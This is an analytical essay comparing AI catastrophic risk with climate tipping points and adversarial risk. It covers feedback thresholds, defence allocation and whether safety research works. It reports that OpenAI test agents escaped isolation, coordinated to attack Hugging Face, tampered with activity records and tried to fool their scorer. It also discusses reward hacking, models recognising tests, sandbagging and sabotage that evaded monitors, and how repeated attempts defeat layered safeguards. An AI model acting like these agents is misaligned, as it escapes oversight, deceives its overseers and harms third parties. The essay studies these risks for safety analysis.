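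*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes AI self-improvement using a reproduction number like that of an epidemic. The number depends on how much an improvement raises research productivity relative to how much harder the next improvement becomes. Above 1, the effects of an improvement multiply from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade. A company with many researchers and chips can progress quickly with a number below 1. It can also pass 1 without any visible jump, because the acceleration starts from zero and builds gradually. After the paper appeared, METR reported that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast, but that finding doesn't show that the number has passed 1.

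Burtsev's model also limits how fast an explosion can go. The effect of a small improvement can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle, so a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle allow at most a factor of 2.25 a year. Rising difficulty can bring the number back below 1. Cunningham and colleagues describe similar temporary "growth spurts". If half the computing in a training run goes to a step that AI can improve and half to one that it can't, even eliminating the first half would only double the efficiency of the whole run.

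The industry as a whole may cross this threshold even if no single company would cross it alone. Suppose that an improvement at either of two companies produces a further gain of 0.7 at the same company and 0.4 at its rival, through published methods or departing staff. The gain within each company is below 1, but the total across both is 1.1. Climate scientists worry about a similar interaction, in which meltwater from a collapsing Greenland ice sheet could help to tip the Atlantic circulation.

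Like a climate tipping point, self-accelerating AI research would have a threshold beyond which a feedback takes over. After crossing its threshold, the simple climate model moves to a known state at x = 1.15, and physicists can say roughly what an Earth without Greenland's ice would be like. AI progress would also eventually run into physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those are.

### Losing the ability to correct AI

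Losing control of AI would mean that people could no longer correct it. Today people notice when an AI system misbehaves, work out why, and retrain it or switch it off. Chan and colleagues explain how automating AI research could weaken people's ability to do each of these things. People who no longer do the research lose the chance to spot problems and, after a while, the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system that helped build its successor could also pass on its flaws.

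If weaker oversight let more problems through, and those problems weakened oversight further, the change would sustain itself. In the attack on Hugging Face, according to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the records of their own activity, which investigators needed to understand the attack. OpenAI still contained the agents, so in the simple model this was a disturbance from which the system recovered.

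The comparison holds only in part, because scientists can measure x and h for an ice sheet, and physics connects them. For control, x might be how reliably people can correct AI and h the share of important work they hand over to it, but nobody has measured how the two are related. There might be no threshold, and control could erode gradually, as Arctic summer ice does, until it is gone. Whether people could then regain it is a separate question from how they would lose it.

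### Warning signs

In the simple model, as h approaches the threshold, the system takes longer to recover from small disturbances, because the slope that pushes it back gets flatter.

| h | Resting point | Time for a small disturbance to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.35 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | 0.81 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 3.7 |

When a system recovers more slowly, its measurements swing more widely and each reading is more like the one before it. Scientists have found such signs in the Amazon, in western Greenland and, less clearly, in the Atlantic. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used sea temperatures since 1870 to estimate that the Atlantic circulation would collapse between 2025 and 2095. The next year Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the same method with other records and other reasonable assumptions, and got dates from 2050 to 8065. The signs can show that a system is becoming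 less stable, but they are a poor guide to when it will tip.

AI developers rely on evaluations, which test whether a model has a particular ability. In one Anthropic exercise, for example, biologists planned the defence of crops. An evaluation is more like a measurement of h than of recovery time. It can show that the push is getting stronger, but developers have to choose the danger line by judgment because nobody can calculate where it is.

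The most useful measurements of self-accelerating AI research come from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues want to know how much developers spend on staff, on experiments and on running AI models that do research, because these shares would show how much each input holds back the others. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but without the starting share, this doesn't show how strong the feedback loop is. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report figures like these.

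For loss of control, the closest counterpart to recovery time might be how long a developer takes to notice and stop a misbehaving system. OpenAI took about a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. It would be a bad sign if similar incidents took longer and longer to resolve, but they would be hard to compare because developers change their models and defences after each one. The Atlantic estimates disagree by thousands of years even with a century and a half of data from a single ocean.

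### A bifurcation model of AI catastrophe

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, applies this mathematics to AI. In the model, an AI system stays safe while a control parameter α is below a critical value and jumps to a harmful state above it. Perrier argues that because α fluctuates at random, the chance of an extreme loss is essentially the chance that α crosses the critical value. If so, regulators could limit the risk of catastrophe by keeping α well below that value, without having to estimate how bad the catastrophe would be.

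Perrier's theorem assumes that the distance α must go past the line shrinks to zero as the loss gets larger, but his worked example violates this assumption. In the example, harm grows with the square root of that distance, so a loss a hundred times as large requires α to go ten thousand times as far past the line. His formula, x³ − αx, also doesn't fit his description, because it has a stable state only when α is above the critical value. If harm occurs only beyond the line, the chance of a large loss still can't exceed the chance of crossing it, but this weaker claim follows without bifurcation theory.

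The practical gap is larger, because Perrier has no data showing that any candidate for α has a critical value. He suggests that α might be training compute, a system's degree of agency or the strength of attacks on it, and calls the choice an open question. Climate scientists began with known feedbacks, such as melting ice sheets sinking into warmer air, and then looked for thresholds. AI researchers would probably need to do the same. The research loop is the best place to start because economists can already list what researchers would have to measure.

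### How thresholds affect the borrowed arguments

The argument for precaution is stronger for AI. The research loop could pass its threshold while progress still looked ordinary, and if r is well above 1, we would have proof only once the explosion was under way. Most climate thresholds would also be crossed with little warning, but the changes that follow usually take decades or longer.

The tail argument is also stronger, because current estimates of r can't rule out either 0.6 or 1.4. Nine doublings of software quality could therefore take about twelve years or only seventeen months. The argument still holds only if spending improves the odds, so it favours spending before a threshold is crossed, on measuring the feedback loop and on ways to slow it.

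Thresholds weaken the argument for putting a price on an externality. Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a limit on quantity is usually safer than a price when damage rises steeply past some point and regulators don't know how firms will respond to one. This applies to both ice sheets and AI, but nobody knows where to set the limit for AI.

The comparison with tipping points does not strengthen the budget argument. A temperature threshold can be converted into tonnes of CO2, which countries can share out. The threshold for self-accelerating AI research depends on how much of the work AI can do and how freely improvements spread, and neither adds up to a total that could be divided this way. The portfolio argument is weaker if an intelligence explosion is possible, because adaptation would have to be ready beforehand, whereas coastal cities would have centuries to retreat from the rising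 sea as an ice sheet melted.

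## What changes when the hazard can react to the defences against it?

The sea rises regardless of the defences people build. A higher sea wall stops more floods without making the next storm stronger or sending it to a different town. But someone who uses AI to attack a power grid can study its defences and pick the weakest point, and some AI systems have already bypassed barriers their developers put up. The usual method of calculating risk doesn't account for hazards that react to defences.

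### How engineers model a storm

Engineers who plan a sea wall start with records of past water levels. Suppose the records show that the water rises above 4 metres in 1 percent of years and above 5 metres in 0.1 percent, and that a flood would cost the town $10 billion. The expected damage is then $100 million a year behind a 4-metre wall and $10 million a year behind a 5-metre wall. The extra metre is worth building if it costs less than $90 million a year over its lifetime.

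This method multiplies the chance of a flood by its cost. Hydrologists can estimate the chance and economists can estimate the cost separately, because the wall has no effect on the storms. Warming raises the sea, which makes the old records less reliable for predicting floods, but scientists can adjust for that. Ice sheets and ocean currents can also change abruptly, but they respond to heat and fresh water, not to the height of the wall.

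### Nine harbours out of ten

Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit any one of ten harbours, and the government has fully protected nine of them. The chance of a loss is 10 percent. If the danger is instead an attacker who can see which harbour is unprotected, the chance is 100 percent.

Suppose the government instead spreads the same money evenly, so that every harbour has a 90 percent chance of withstanding whatever hits it. The chance of a loss from the storm is still 10 percent, but the chance of a loss from the attacker falls from 100 percent to 10 percent.

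Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, worked out in general terms how best to divide money between sites that need defending. The best policy against chance is to concentrate money on the sites where it has the most effect, while the best policy against an opponent is to spread it to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable site. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing money proportionally.

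Secrecy also helps against an attacker, but not against a storm. If the government could hide which harbour it had left unprotected, the attacker would have to guess, and the chance of a loss would fall back to 10 percent.

### Three safeguards against one searcher

AI developers usually rely on several safeguards at once. Suppose a model has three, and each independently fails on 10 percent of dangerous requests. A request then has a 0.1 percent chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) of getting past all three. That is a fair estimate if dangerous requests arrive more or less at random. But someone who tries 1,000 versions of a request has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through, and someone who tries 5,000 has a 99 percent chance.

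Attackers need far fewer attempts if they can tell which safeguard stopped them. A lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 30 tries. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack describes a similar danger in computer security, where AI agents can combine weaknesses into a route of attack that people miss when they assess each weakness separately. It recommends overlapping controls that don't depend on one another, so an attacker has to beat all of them at once.

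Developers can also limit the number of attempts, since an account that sends hundreds of similar dangerous requests is fairly easy to spot and block. But nobody can count the attempts made on a downloaded open-weight model.

### Lessons from terrorism

American officials faced the same problem after the attacks of September 2001, when they had to decide which bridges, ports and power stations to protect. They commonly used the formula

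risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

where threat is the chance of an attack, vulnerability the chance that it succeeds, and consequence the damage. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that people who try to estimate an attacker's actions directly can get mistaken answers, because attackers adapt. If officials halve the vulnerability of one port, the formula halves the risk there and leaves the risk at other ports unchanged, although the attackers may simply go elsewhere. Cox preferred models in which the defender first predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses among the defences.

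Even publishing a risk estimate can change the risk. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. Attackers who read the ranking might avoid the top two because they expect strong defences there, and the bottom two because those attacks would probably fail. They would then choose the middle one, making the ranking wrong. If they instead chose whichever attack the experts ranked first, even a random ranking would correctly predict the attack.

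Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attackers choose between plan A, which has a 30 percent chance of success, and plan B, which has a 60 percent chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut that number to 100,000 for one plan or to 200,000 for both. The table gives the expected deaths calculated from these numbers.

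| Defence | Attackers know only the odds | Attackers can find out in advance whether B will work |
|---|---|---|
| Strong defence against B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Weaker defence against both | 120,000 | 144,000 |

If the attackers know only the odds, they choose B, and the defender should concentrate on it. If they can test B first, they switch to A whenever B would fail, and the defender does better by covering both. The better defence depends on what the attackers can learn, which the formula leaves out.

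Records of past attacks can mislead too. Brown and Cox describe a defender who sees that attacks of type A succeeded 46 percent of the time and attacks of type B 11 percent, and so strengthens the defences against A. But skilled attackers had mostly chosen A, and unskilled attackers had mostly chosen B. Skilled attackers succeeded 50 percent of the time with A and 91 percent with B, while unskilled attackers succeeded 5 percent of the time with A and 10 percent with B. If the new defences push attackers towards B, the success rate of each group will roughly double.

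*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) proposed a method that combines risk analysis with game theory. Game theorists usually assume that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, which is unrealistic for terrorists who hide both. In this method, the defender models the attackers' decision from their point of view, with probability distributions for whatever she doesn't know about their aims and beliefs. She then solves their decision problem for many values drawn from those distributions, and estimates the probability of each attack as the share of cases in which they choose it.

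*Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, by Rios and Rios Insua, illustrates how a defence can affect the chance of an attack, using the example of undercover marshals on aeroplanes. In the example, a hijacking succeeds 10 percent of the time with marshals on board and 80 percent without them. Given the values the paper assigns to each outcome, marshals are worth using if the chance of an attempt is above about 31 percent. But that chance depends partly on whether the hijackers expect marshals, so officials also have to model what the hijackers think officials will do, and so on. The officials stop when they have no more information to add, put in a deliberately vague guess, and check how much the answer depends on it.

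### Who does the choosing in AI?

People who misuse AI clearly choose how to respond to defences. If a model refuses a request, they can reword it, try another company's model or download an open-weight one. According to OpenAI's technical report, criminals and other attackers can be expected to run groups of AI agents deliberately, which is a credible near-term threat. Investigators often know what such people want, so adversarial risk analysis suits these cases fairly well. Frontier developers also react to safety rules and to one another, as in the race to build more capable systems.

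Whether AI systems themselves choose in this sense is more disputed, and people on both sides cite what happened at Hugging Face.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. Each AI agent had to break into a flawed program inside an isolated virtual computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the test ran without many of the safeguards in the company's products, to measure the models' full abilities. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

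Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 participating agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they got into some of the company's main systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93 percent were among the 198 that no model had solved.

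After agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI's security staff blocked one route, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the affected service. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to exchange messages and reach the internet. A storm doesn't respond to repairs to a wall by finding another way through.

Within hours, the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they got their answers, so they looked for ways to learn how it worked and to fool it. METR thinks this was the main reason for the attack, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The scorer didn't check how they got their answers, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

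Three investigators, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had to leave much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI tools, which they said were often unreliable. They looked almost entirely at the week from 7 to 13 July.

### Goals or learned habits?

One interpretation is that the agents were goal-directed. They divided up work and kept projects going for days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the same inquiry, describes "sacrificial" agents that ended their own attempts so that others could learn how the scorer responded. Some agents refused to join because the attack was unethical, while others wrote that it was probably unauthorised but carried on. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that,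 in her personal view, the attack was a major warning shot and possibly the last one people would get.

Hattiangadi and colleagues reject this interpretation. They argue that language models lack the intentions of human agents, so nobody can hold a model accountable, and they blame OpenAI's training and supervision instead. The Breakthrough Journal article finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. It notes that human hackers have used many of the tactics for decades and argues that deliberate misuse by people is a far more obvious danger. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

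There is good evidence that training and poor supervision contributed. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that probing of off-limits systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded this probing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several earlier signs. When OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software from its ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, but a decrease is believable.

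The two interpretations are compatible, because training that rewards persistent searching can produce a system that searches persistently, but they lead to different predictions. If careless training and supervision explain everything, better training tasks and closer monitoring should stop such attacks. If more capable systems also get better at avoiding monitoring, those measures will help only for a while. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether a developer's remedies would reliably address the cause.

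People can calculate the risk, however, without knowing whether an AI system has intentions. Bacteria have none, but an antibiotic that kills most of them leaves the resistant ones to multiply, so doctors can't assume that a drug will keep working. A hazard is adaptive if the danger shifts when the defence changes, as it did within days in July.

### Goodhart's law

Optimisation can make a test unreliable even when nobody intends it to. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply his observation, known as Goodhart's law, to any measure that becomes a target.

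Suppose one in every thousand of a model's attempts happens to exploit a flaw in the scoring and earns full marks. If training rewards the best of ten attempts, the winner has a 1 percent chance of being an exploit. With 1,000 attempts the chance is 63 percent, and with 10,000 the winner is almost certain to be an exploit. These are the same odds as for the attacker facing three safeguards, but here no one is looking for the flaw. Training reinforces whatever scored highest, so the model becomes more likely to use the exploit again.

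OpenAI gives an example from a decade ago, when one of its programs played a boat-racing game. The program earned points by hitting targets along the course, and it learned to hit the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

Developers can patch the flaws they find, and OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of those it has seen. They can also keep some tests out of training, so that training can't reward a model for exploiting them. But a model with a general habit of looking for shortcuts can still look for them in a test it has never seen, which is probably part of what happened in July.

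### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A test is also less informative if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, while people scored 0.92.

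Later that year, Bronson Schoen and colleagues from OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research trained the model o3 not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from users. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, and they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement. Developers have since replaced the models used in both studies with more capable ones.

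Knowing that it is being tested doesn't always make a model behave better. The agents in July wrote at length about how OpenAI would score them, and that reasoning led many of them to attack Hugging Face. Bad behaviour in a test still shows that a model can behave that way, but good behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks because the model may behave differently in ordinary use.

### Choosers in the climate problem

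The people who cause emissions react to climate rules, even though the climate itself doesn't. From 1989 to 2002, oil, coal and car companies, among others, supported the Global Climate Coalition, an American lobby group that opposed mandatory emission cuts and stressed the uncertainty of the science. These companies had more reason to resist as government action became more likely.

Firms have also gamed the measurements. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which mainly harm people's lungs. Official CO2 figures also became less reliable. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that new European cars' CO2 emissions on the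 road exceeded their official test results by less than 10 percent in 2001 and by about 40 percent in 2015. Much of the gap came from legal choices, such as testing cars under unusually favourable conditions.

A scheme under the Kyoto Protocol is an example of Goodhart's law applied to a carbon price. Factories that made a common refrigerant also produced a waste gas called HFC-23, and they could earn credits by destroying it. Destroying a tonne earned as many credits as cutting 11,700 tonnes of CO2 and cost very little. Researchers found signs that some plants produced more of the gas than necessary while they could earn credits for destroying it. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

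Polluting companies could mislead regulators, but they couldn't change how the atmosphere responds. Measurements of the air can eventually expose large errors in official emissions figures, as they did with a banned CFC. AI regulators depend much more on tests that a developer or a model might game.

### How a reacting hazard affects the borrowed arguments

When a hazard can react, spending on defences against one kind of attack may only shift attackers towards another, so the tail argument favours measures that work against many kinds. A history of few attacks is also less reassuring than a history of few storms, because attackers may not yet have tried the methods that work best.

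The precautionary argument is stronger, because a model can pass its tests and still be dangerous. But on its own, the argument doesn't specify what evidence of safety would be enough, and developers could reasonably ask for a standard.

The externality and budget arguments both depend on governments measuring something, and people will game that measure. A tax or cap on training compute would reward developers for finding ways to build the same abilities with less compute. Making developers pay for actual harm is harder to game.

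The portfolio argument is weaker where adaptation means building fixed defences, because attackers can learn to get around them. Brown and Cox instead recommend spending on resilient systems, which keep working or recover quickly after many kinds of disruption. For example, a power grid that can restart after any failure protects people even if nobody predicted the form of the attack.

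## Can research remove the danger itself?

If researchers learned to build AI systems that weren't misaligned, people would need fewer defences against misalignment. Climate research can't remove the danger in this way, because no discovery will stop CO2 from trapping heat. Misalignment comes from how developers train AI systems, so better training might reduce it without making the systems less capable. There is some evidence that this is possible, but researchers can't yet tell how much today's methods reduce the chance of a catastrophe, and these methods do much less against misuse.

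### What no discovery can change

When the amount of CO2 in the air rises, the extra heat it traps, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, is roughly

5.35 × ln(C / C₀)

where C₀ is the old concentration of CO2 in the air and C the new one. For a doubling, this standard approximation gives 3.7 watts. The IPCC's 2021 report gives 3.9, mainly because it includes quick changes in the air and clouds. Over the whole planet, 3.7 watts per square metre is about a hundred times the rate at which humanity uses energy. Scientists may refine the figure, but they can't lower it.

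Research can still make it cheaper to avoid emitting CO2, as it did by lowering the price of solar panels and batteries, or to remove CO2 from the air afterwards. Researchers can also look for ways to cool the planet without removing the CO2.

### Cooling the planet from outside

Solar geoengineering means reflecting a little sunlight away from the Earth. The most studied method would use aircraft to spread sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it forms reflective particles. Volcanic eruptions can cool the planet in the same way. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released about 15 million tonnes of the gas, and the Earth's surface cooled by about half a degree over the following year or so. Reflecting between 1.5 and 2 percent of incoming sunlight would roughly offset the warming from a doubling of CO2.

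It would also be cheap enough for many governments to fund alone. In 2018 Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated that a programme could start for a little over $2 billion a year.

But the CO2 would still be there, and it would keep making the oceans more acidic as it dissolved, which harms corals and shellfish. Rainfall would change too, because dimmer sunlight evaporates less water, and some regions could lose rain they depend on. The particles fall out of the upper air within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them for as long as CO2 levels remained high, possibly for centuries.

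If the flights stopped, the warming that the particles had masked would return, most of it within a decade or two. Researchers call this termination shock. If the particles were masking 1 °C and it all returned in ten years, the planet would warm almost four times as fast as it does now, giving farmers and wildlife far less time to adjust. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that people have exaggerated this danger, because governments could keep spare aircraft and restart within months. Their argument is good for a technical breakdown but much weaker for a long war or a collapse of the governments involved.

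### What a delay is worth

Aircraft have become much safer without becoming less useful. Fatal accidents per flight on commercial jets have fallen by well over 90 percent since the early 1960s, because engineers changed the machines and the way people operate them. Research could likewise reduce the danger of misalignment without making AI less useful. But aircraft engineers learned a great deal from crashes, and an AI catastrophe could leave no one able to fix the design. Researchers would need to prevent misalignment before such a catastrophe, so time is valuable if they use it well.

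Suppose that launching a powerful AI system today carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and that research cuts this chance continuously at a rate of 20 percent a year. If the launch waits t years, the chance is

10% × e^(−0.2t)

After two years it is 6.7 percent. The table gives the chance for other rates of progress.

| Rate at which research cuts the risk | Launch after 1 year | Launch after 2 years | Launch after 5 years |
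|---|---|---|---|
| 0% a year | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% a year | 9.5% | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| 20% a year | 8.2% | 6.7% | 3.7% |
| 50% a year | 6.1% | 3.7% | 0.8% |

If research achieves nothing, a delay only postpones the same risk. People would still have the years in between, but those years have dangers of their own. Suppose launching now carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, while war, disease and existing AI systems together carry a 1 percent risk each year, which a safe launch would end. If research cuts the AI risk at 20 percent a year, waiting lowers the total risk for about 3.7 years, until the AI risk is just under 5 percent. If research cuts it at only 5 percent a year, waiting always raises the total risk, because the first year removes about half a percentage point of AI risk and adds about one point from the other dangers.

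Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does a similar calculation for AI far more capable than people, but counts ordinary deaths from ageing and disease as the main harm from waiting. For a 20 percent starting risk, he estimates that the best delay is longest when research makes steady but not very rapid progress. He recommends launching at once if research cuts the risk by 1 percent a year, and waiting about eight months at 10 percent, 2.6 years at 50 percent and 1.3 years at 90 percent.

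These delays are short because Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations and assumes that a successful launch would give people alive today another 1,400 years on average. Launching immediately then raises their life expectancy unless the chance of killing everyone is above 97 percent. Most people also care whether their children and humanity survive them, and would not accept that risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) model AI that raises economic growth to 30 percent a year, and find that a planner should develop it only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent.

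### How much a month of research achieves

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when one more month of pause is worth having:

value of a month = m × A − w

m is the share of all later danger that a month of research removes, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of running the current system for that month. In Gan's scenario, taken from the AI Futures Project, AI goes from automating all programming to beating top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Expressed as a sum of monthly dangers, that chance is 1.386, because 1 − e^(−1.386) is 0.75. At the start m is 0.086 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause removes a net 0.117 or so of the 1.386. A year's pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent.

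The value of a pause falls as development goes on. By about month 16 it is negative, because the current system is already dangerous and new knowledge can no longer reduce much of the danger. So pausing early is better if knowledge gained on early systems still works on later ones. Gan finds that the best time to start a year-long pause is about month 9 if stronger systems make research three times as productive and half the early knowledge goes out of date.

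None of this shows that a year of research would remove that much danger. Gan chose the value of m that reproduces the AI Futures Project's guess of 40 percent, and he points out that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. In the scenario, a government wants to keep the danger below about 5 percent a month without delaying development by more than a year. Gan's most useful result is that no policy can guarantee both unless research is at least 57 percent as productive as he assumed. A government that can't rule out a lower figure has to give up one of the two guarantees.

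### Jones's model of spending

Delay is one way to get more safety research, and money is another. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will be built anyway and works out how much of its income society should spend on making it safer. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, describes a person who has income y, spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. She chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

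u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

The first term is her satisfaction from consuming now. In the second, V is the value of the rest of her life, β discounts it because it comes later, and δ(x) is the chance that AI kills everyone at the end of a period of about ten years. Spending lowers that chance according to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−ax)

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. The parameter φ (phi) is the largest share of that risk that spending can remove, and the parameter a sets how quickly spending removes it.

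Jones starts with a 1 percent risk, half of it removable, and assumes that spending a year's national income would remove half of the removable part. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of national income every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones gives no weight to future generations in this calculation. The recommended spending is high because avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to someone whose life is valued at $10 million, and that is more than the average American's share of a year's output.

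He then ran the model 10 million times with different values, such as a risk from 0 to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of income. It was at least 1 percent of income in 65.1 percent of runs and zero in 33.1 percent. If society also values a future generation as large as the present one, spending at least 1 percent was best in 84.2 percent of runs.

The zeros show how much depends on whether research works. Spending nothing is best when roughly

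ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ (xi) is the share of the removable risk that a year's income would remove, T is the number of years, and W is what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, in years of income. In Jones's starting case this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If research were a fifth as effective, it would be 0.6, and spending nothing would be best.

Jones had no data on ξ or φ, so he gave every value in a wide range the same chance. His 65.1 percent reflects those assumptions and shouldn't be read as a 65 percent chance that the spending would be worthwhile. One percent of US national income is also about $300 billion a year, far more than the few people now working on AI safety could use well. The model still strongly supports spending much more than today, as long as research has some reasonable chance of working. Growiec and Prettner find that their planner would give up at least 10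 percent of consumption every year even at the low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic. But they assume that giving up that consumption removes the risk entirely, which is the point most in doubt.

### Testing automated alignment research

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, published by Anthropic in August 2026, provides some of the best evidence so far that alignment research can succeed on known problems. It covers ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery, seeking power and exploiting flaws in a goal, each studied in small open-weight models that showed it. For each behaviour, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single chip, and built on one another's results.

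In all ten cases, the highest-scoring method also reduced the bad behaviour on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten behaviours, from 28 people who had published on these problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, while the human ideas closed 20 percent.

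Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people is not fair. The human researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't test and improve their ideas, while each figure for the agents is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The evidence that the methods preserved ability is also limited. The models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The check could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so it ruled out a collapse but not a moderate loss.

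Claude Sonnet 5 did better in a more realistic test than the human comparison might suggest. It had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The improved version scored 65 percent, against 72 percent for the released model. If this holds up, a developer could use one generation of AI to align the next. But these tests covered failures that people had already described and could measure. The researchers warn that new or rare failures may have no test, and that harder ones may appear only during tasks that last for days, which makes each experiment much slower. They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and more determined cheating would be harder to catch.

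### Can anyone tell whether it worked?

Nobody can observe the 10 percent in the earlier formula, so researchers measure bad behaviour in tests and hope that reducing it also reduces the chance of catastrophe. Rare failures are hard to rule out even with good tests. To be 95 percent confident that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 tries, a tester needs about 30,000 tries without a failure, under conditions that resemble real use. Anthropic examined security incidents involving its own models and found that its audits before release had not revealed such serious misalignment. It added tests for that behaviour, which will help if future failures are similar.

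OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that misbehaviour doesn't have to grow with ability. But Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, is harder to monitor, because Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it deliberately did badly on tests without being caught, and sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

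OpenAI stresses that the evasion came mostly from tests in which people had asked for it, and that it found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. But it takes the trend seriously and calls for ways to audit a model that don't depend on reading its chain of thought. The trend matters because a drop in flags is reassuring only if the monitor still catches misbehavior.

Some of the change comes from design choices. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a more efficient design that passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly. Several safety experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers had co-written a paper that called monitoring a model's reasoning valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. AI researchers can therefore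 lose safety tools as well as gain them, whereas climate research doesn't stop thermometers from working.

### Safety work that speeds up the race

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them worried about safety, published a method for training a system on people's judgments of which of two behaviours was better. OpenAI later used the same method to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, which set off the present commercial race. The method made models more helpful and less abusive, but it also contributed to the flattery that Bengio describes.

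It is difficult to require companies to do more safety research. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that outsiders can tell whether chips are training a model or serving customers, but have more trouble telling safety research from capability research. A company could therefore meet a safety research quota with work it wanted to do anyway.

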